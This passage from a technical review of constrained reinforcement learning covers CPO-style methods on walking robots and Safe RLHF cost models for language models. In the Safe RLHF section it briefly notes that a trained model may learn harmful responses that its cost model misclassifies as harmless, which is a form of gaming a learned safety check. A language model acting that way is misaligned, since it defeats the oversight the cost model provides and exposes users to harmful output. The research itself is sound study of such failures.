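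Such a test could separate two causes of violations, the shift in visited states and noise in the measured cost return. In the two-step room problem, the error from the shift is the product of two changes in the policy. Cutting $\delta$ to a tenth makes each change about 3.2 times smaller, so the error becomes ten times smaller. The noise doesn't depend on $\delta$. If violations per update fell steeply as $\delta$ shrank, the shift in states would be a likely cause. If they barely changed, noise would be more likely.

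A smaller radius could even increase total violations, because recovery would take longer. In the worked example with an excess of 0.5, CPO returns to the limit in two updates at $\delta=0.02$, with a cost regret of 0.6. At $\delta=0.002$ it needs four updates, and the regret is about 1.24. An experiment on $\delta$ should therefore record both how often violations begin and how long they last. It could also compare each update's predicted cost with the new policy's average cost over many episodes, as Gao and colleagues did for the critic.

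### What exact cost estimates would not cure

None of these studies measures how much each cause contributes to violations, and the causes interact, since noise does more harm when a policy is close to its limit. Their relative importance also seems to depend on the task. On the 2017 tasks, CPO without cost shaping exceeded the limit only slightly, so all the errors together did little harm. On velocity tasks, the main cause is probably that CPO moves right up to the limit with noisy estimates, since C-TRPO had much less regret on three of the four tasks without a better critic. On navigation tasks, C-TRPO helped much less, and the main cause may well be a critic that underestimates danger near obstacles. The evidence for this is weaker because MICE both corrects the critic and adds a safety margin, so its results don't isolate the effect of correcting the critic.

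Exact cost estimates would remove the noise and the critic's errors, but the surrogate would still weight states by how often the old policy visits them. In both the room problem and the warehouse with the one-way annex, the surrogate underestimated the cost even though every advantage was exact.

The theorem for MICE has the same limitation. It bounds the new policy's cost return by

$$J_C(\pi_{k+1})\le d-I+\frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\epsilon_C}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

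where $I$ is the discounted total of the extra cost under the new policy. This is CPO's bound with the limit lowered by $I$, and the error term is unchanged. The practical update doesn't fully provide even that margin. At the current policy, the constraint in the theorem already includes the extra cost, but the linearised version that MICE adds to CPO starts from $J_C(\pi_k)-d$ without it. The memory can still change the direction of the step.

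Even with exact estimates, CPO would still be caught in the recovery trap at a cost limit of zero, because Wagner and colleagues already assume in their proof that recovery minimises the true cost.

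## Tests on robots and in language-model training

Outside the standard benchmarks, researchers have used constrained training mainly for walking robots and language models. Most robotics teams train in simulation and then copy the finished policy to the real robot. Their tests can show whether a limit that held in simulation still holds on hardware, but they provide little evidence about safety during training, because simulated falls cause no damage.

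### Walking policies trained in simulation

In *Guided Constrained Policy Optimization for Dynamic Quadrupedal Robot Locomotion*, Gangapurwala, Mitchell and Havoutis (2020) made an early attempt to use CPO's own update problem to train ANYmal, a 33 kg four-legged robot, to follow velocity commands. They saw no improvement after 5 billion simulated steps. They then switched to PPO with a fixed penalty on cost, combined it with imitation of a conventional controller, and restored the explicit cost limit only after this had converged. The finished policy ran on the real robot. The single failure is weak evidence against CPO, because a coding error or a poor setting could also have caused it.

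Kim, Oh and colleagues (2023), in *Not Only Rewards But Also Constraints*, used cost limits mainly to reduce engineering work. (They are not the Kim and Oh who developed TRC.) Walking controllers often need ten or more reward terms with hand-tuned weights, but this team used three reward terms and eleven limits, on quantities such as joint angles, motor torque and foot slip. In a small demonstration, they corrected three faults in a robot's walk by setting three limits, one after another. Correcting the same faults with penalties took nine rounds of tuning.

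Their algorithm is a version of Interior-point Policy Optimization (IPO), which adds a logarithmic barrier for each limit to the reward, so that the push away from a limit grows as the policy approaches it:

$$J(\pi)+\frac1t\sum_k\ln\left(d_k-J_{C_k}(\pi)\right)$$

P3O, the penalty method from the earlier comparisons, subtracts an amount proportional to the excess over a limit and ignores cost below it.

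The slope of IPO's barrier gives each cost a weight of $1/(t\times\text{margin})$. Kim and colleagues set $t=100$, so a cost with a margin of 4 has a weight of 0.0025, and one with a margin of 0.1 has a weight of 0.1. The barrier is undefined above the limit, so they temporarily raise any limit that the policy exceeds to the current cost plus 2% of the original limit. With a limit of 5 and a current cost of 10, the temporary limit is 10.1. The temporary limit falls as the cost falls.

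One study compared IPO with P3O on a simulated four-legged robot, Raibo, after 1.6 billion steps. The reward is negative because all its terms are penalties.

| Measure | IPO | P3O |
|---|---|---|
| Reward | −0.242 | −0.271 |
| Torque use (lower is better) | 24.8 | 26.2 |
| Ability to cross varied terrain, from 0 to 1 | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| Joint position cost, limit 0.025 | 0.015 | 0.025 |
| Foot slip in m/s, limit 0.2 | 0.15 | 0.20 |
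| Asymmetry, limit 0.1 | 0.07 | 0.10 |

P3O's policy ended up right at several limits, while IPO's kept a margin and still earned more reward. IPO's margin depends on $t$. At $t=10$ the margin was larger, but the robot followed commands less well. At $t=1{,}000$ unwanted body movement reached 0.45, above the limit of 0.35.

Kim and colleagues compared CPO with these methods only on computing time. CPO's time per update grew linearly with the number of constraints, while IPO's and P3O's hardly changed. The comparison therefore provides no evidence about how well a robot trained with CPO would have walked or stayed within the limits.

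The IPO policies were trained entirely in simulation and then run on two real robots, Raibo and Mini-cheetah. In about 25 minutes of sensor data from Raibo's outdoor walks, the costs for joint angle, joint speed and torque were 0.007, 0.001 and 0.002, all well below the limit of 0.025. This is good evidence that policies trained to meet limits in simulation can also meet them on hardware, although it covers only three of the eleven limits.

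Lee, Schroth and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of Constrained Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Legged Locomotion*, compared five first-order methods and left out CPO, PCPO and TRPO-Lag because they require second-order computation. One of the five, CRPO, raises reward while the policy is within its limit and lowers cost while it is not. The simulated robot had to walk on flat ground without any joint exceeding 6 radians per second. The table gives reward and violations per episode for the first settings the team tried and for the best of up to five settings. The prefix "N" marks versions with normalised cost advantages.

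| Algorithm | First settings | Best settings |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, no limit | 24.96; 533 | – |
| N-P3O | 24.13; 0.49 | 24.13; 0.49 |
| P3O | 25.23; 61.8 | 24.13; 0.96 |
| PPO-Lag | 1.69; 0.02 | 23.68; 0.99 |
| N-IPO | 24.97; 2.64 | 24.67; 1.33 |
| CRPO | 24.97; 7.36 | 22.28; 0.96 |
| FOCOPS | 4.59; 0.10 | 22.65; 15.8 |

With good settings, most of the methods performed similarly. N-P3O divides the cost advantages by their standard deviation and rescales the measured excess to match. It needed no tuning, whereas ordinary P3O needed a penalty weight of 120 to get below one violation per episode.

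Lee and colleagues trained N-P3O in simulation for a robot with wheels on its legs and ran the finished policy on the real machine. They set a speed limit of 6 radians per second and a torque limit of 75 newton-metres, below the motors' physical limits of about 8 and 100. When the robot crossed a 20 cm block, it slowed down before stepping off, stayed within the torque limit and briefly exceeded the speed limit twice. A PPO policy trained with penalties for the same violations sped up before the step and exceeded the limits more often. Across all the hardware tests, both policies sometimes exceeded the speed and torque limits, so setting them below the physical limits was probably useful. The published version, *Exploring Constrained Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Quadrupedal Locomotion* (2024), covers three robot models.

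### ECO and humanoid walking

*ECO* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) limited energy use and left-right asymmetry in BRUCE, a 70 cm humanoid robot. It compared PPO-Lag with IPO, P3O and CRPO in simulation, with ten seeds each, but not with CPO. Under PPO-Lag, the robot met the energy limit of 60 joules per 24 seconds and kept walking. P3O met both limits more slowly, and CRPO was unstable. IPO exceeded the energy limit with a small barrier weight and became so cautious with a large one that its episodes ended early.

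The discount factor for energy was 0.9 per step. At 100 steps per second, the discounted cost covers about a tenth of a second, while the limit covers 24 seconds. As with the undiscounted benchmark limits, this mismatch should harm a Lagrangian method less than it harms CPO.

Again, the team trained in simulation and ran only the finished policies on the real robot. Over ten walks of ten seconds at about 0.12 m/s, the motors used 1.7 watts with ECO, 3.9 with a PPO policy that had an energy penalty, and 9.1 with a conventional model-based controller. ECO used 55% less power than PPO on the real robot but only 30% less in the simulator used for training. The researchers selected hardware runs with similar speeds from a larger set, so the exact figure for the real robot is uncertain.

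Training got worse when Huang and colleagues added limits on foot height, foot slip and self-collision. Episodes became shorter with PPO-Lag, IPO and P3O, and none of the three met the self-collision limit. The researchers suggest that a humanoid has fewer safe ways to move than a four-legged robot, and that costs on different scales interfere with each other. The first explanation can't fully account for the result, because Kim and colleagues trained a simulated humanoid, Atlas, within all eleven of their limits. Kim and colleagues normalised every cost advantage, which Huang and colleagues propose as a remedy for the interference between costs.

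IPO, N-P3O and PPO-Lag each performed best in one of the three comparisons, and each team went on to use its best-performing method on its robot. The results more consistently support using explicit limits than any one algorithm for enforcing them.

### Many constraints and fast simulators

With eleven limits, CPO needs twelve conjugate gradient calculations and a search for eleven multipliers. Penalty, barrier and Lagrangian methods add all the costs to a single objective and need only one gradient, however many costs there are. Kim and colleagues optimised IPO with TRPO, which still uses conjugate gradients, but only once per update. Much of the saving in computation therefore comes from merging the costs and doesn't require giving up second-order steps.

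The critics also have to scale with the number of constraints. For ten constraints, Kim and colleagues used one network with ten outputs instead of ten separate networks. This used a tenth as many parameters and reduced computation time from 0.56 to 0.23 seconds, with similar reward.

Parallel simulation collects data faster, so the update takes up a larger share of the total time. Huang and colleagues simulated 8,192 robots at once, collecting about 786,000 steps per update. In Lee and colleagues' experiments, collecting a batch took 0.74 seconds and N-P3O's update took 0.19. If a second-order update took ten times as long, each iteration would take 2.6 seconds instead of 0.9. But if a real robot needed ten minutes to collect a batch, the extra 1.7 seconds would add less than 0.3%. The argument against CPO based on computing time is therefore weakest for training on real hardware, where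 a limit on every update would matter most.

Easily generated simulated data also reduces the need for such a limit. Kim and colleagues state that safe exploration is not important when the robot trains in simulation. Their rule for raising a limit when the policy exceeds it reflects this. Under that rule, CPO's argument would allow the cost of an unsafe policy to rise by 2% of the original limit plus the usual error term, even with an exact update.

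### Learning on a real robot

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Legged Locomotion*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) trained a policy directly on a real 12.7 kg four-legged robot. They used a backup controller for safety rather than CPO or PCPO, although Yang also led the PCPO paper. The backup takes over when the robot's height, tilt or sideways speed leaves a safe range. In simulation, it hands control back once an approximate model of the robot predicts that the learning policy will stay within the range for a set number of steps. On the real robot, the team skipped this prediction to save computation and ran the backup for one second at a time.

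The robot learned an energy-saving gait in 45 minutes and a narrow "catwalk" gait in 29 minutes, both from scratch and without a fall. It fell fewer than five times in 28 minutes of practice at balancing on two legs, a skill it had already begun to learn in simulation. The backup controlled 20% of steps at the start of training on the energy-saving gait and almost none by the end, but it still controlled 67.5% of steps at the end of the balancing task.

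Yang and colleagues used PCPO as a baseline only in simulation, where its reward and number of falls were both middling. They left it out of the hardware tests, along with TRPO and a penalty method, because each update needed ten runs and these baselines could not complete ten runs without falling. The theory of CPO and PCPO does not help with this problem, because it limits the cost of the policy after an update, and an untrained walking policy can damage the robot before the first update.

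Even with the backup, the robot fell in about 2.5% of 13,600 training runs on the simulated catwalk task. When the model predicted further ahead, the robot fell less often but also earned less reward, because the backup intervened more often.

### A learned cost for language models

For a language model, the state is the prompt plus the text so far, the action is the next token (a word or part of one), and the policy is the model itself. The usual training method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), first trains a reward model to predict which of two responses people prefer. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* points out that the boundary between safe and unsafe text is partly social, so the cost, like the reward, has to come from human judgement.

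For *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) had crowdworkers rank responses separately for helpfulness and harm, and label each response safe or unsafe. One model learned a reward from the helpfulness rankings, and another learned a cost $C(x,y)$ for response $y$ to prompt $x$ from the harm rankings and safety labels. The training objective pushes costs above zero for harmful responses and below zero for harmless ones. Under the model, a cost of 2 corresponds to an 88% chance that a response is harmful.

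The cost model scores only complete responses, so a critic predicts the final cost at each token. Suppose a user asks for something dangerous and the critic initially predicts a cost of 0. If the next token starts to comply and the prediction rises to 3, that token has a one-step cost advantage of $+3$. If it starts a refusal and the prediction falls to $-3$, its advantage is $-3$. At the last token, the cost model's score replaces the prediction. *PKU-SafeRLHF* (2024) calculates the reward and cost advantages with generalised advantage estimation and combines them in a PPO-Lagrangian loss, with weights of $1/(1+\lambda)$ for reward and $\lambda/(1+\lambda)$ for cost.

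Dai and colleagues first required $C(x,y)\le0$ for every response, then limited only the average cost because reinforcement learning can't easily guarantee the stricter version. The limit on the average is much weaker because costs can be negative, so safe responses can offset harmful ones. For example, nine responses with a cost of −2 and one with a cost of +15 average −0.3, which meets a limit of zero even though one response in ten is harmful.

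Over three rounds of training Alpaca-7B, a small chat model, the share of responses that crowdworkers labelled harmful fell from 53.08% to 2.45%. Human judges also found the final model more helpful. The constraint wasn't the only cause of the improvement, because from the second round onwards researchers attacked the model with prompts to find new weaknesses and added those prompts to the training data. In a separate test, which GPT-4 judged for helpfulness and harm, none of seven fixed penalty weights from 0.01 to 100 matched the adaptive multiplier.

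Here learning took place on the real system, since training changed the language model itself. But the prompts came from a dataset, and paid annotators, rather than users, saw the harmful responses produced during training. The limit also depends on the cost model, which classified 95.6% of test responses correctly in the first round but only about 85% in the next two. A policy trained against it may learn to give harmful responses that the cost model classifies as harmless.

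Later work mostly changes how training enforces the limit. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025) extends the method to models that accept images. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) replaces the multiplier with a fixed penalty that applies only when a batch's mean cost exceeds the limit, much like P3O. *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) again uses a Lagrangian method, training a 70-million-parameter model with the 7-billion-parameter cost model from *Safe RLHF*.

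*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) leaves the language model unchanged and applies the trade-off between reward and cost while the model generates text. The paper also describes three other successors. HC-RLHF requires the safety condition to hold with high confidence, RAD constrains the whole distribution of costs, and SafeDPO replaces reinforcement learning with supervised learning.

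### Two uses of KL divergence

These methods usually include a KL divergence, but its role differs from that of CPO's trust region. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* writes the *Safe RLHF* problem as

$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}[r]-\beta D_{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})\quad\text{subject to}\quad\mathbb{E}[c]\le\tau$$

where $\tau$ is the cost limit and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a fixed reference model, typically the one from before reinforcement learning. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) uses the same kind of penalty in its Lagrangian.

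The KL penalty limits the policy's total distance from the reference. If the reference meets the cost limit, the best policy's reward minus its penalty must be at least the reference's reward, so its KL divergence can't exceed its gain in reward divided by $\beta$. With $\beta=0.1$ and a gain of 2, the divergence is at most 20. The penalty doesn't limit the cost, and if the reference were Alpaca-7B, which gave harmful responses to about half the test prompts, it would even pull the policy back towards harmful behaviour.

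CPO instead limits the divergence between successive policies. This keeps each cost prediction roughly right but, as shown earlier, doesn't prevent drift from the starting point.

Suppose the reference model chooses between two opening tokens with equal probability. One policy chooses the first token 90% of the time, and the next policy chooses it 10% of the time. Both have a KL divergence of 0.37 from the reference, but the divergence between them is 1.76. A KL penalty towards the reference is therefore the same for both policies, while a trust region with a radius of 0.01 would rule out moving from one to the other in a single update.

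PPO-based methods such as *PKU-SafeRLHF* compare successive policies, because they clip the ratio of new to old token probabilities. *Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) calls this clipping a soft trust region, in contrast to TRPO's hard limit. Clipping doesn't bound the KL divergence.

Some methods for training language models also set a hard limit on how far each update can move the model. *TROLL* (2025) projects the new probabilities for each token back to within a fixed KL divergence of the old ones, and *QUATRO* (2026) limits the divergence separately for each prompt. Neither paper includes a cost constraint in its update.

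None of these robot or language-model studies applies CPO's guarantee by calculating a bound on the next policy's cost and enforcing it during training. For language models, *Safe RLHF* provides the necessary cost advantages and *TROLL* provides the hard KL limits, but combining them would give a useful bound only for tiny steps. For responses of 500 tokens and a cost between 0 and 1, the $T^{3/2}$ bound described earlier would require a KL limit of about 0.000007 per token to keep the error in the predicted cost below 0.1.
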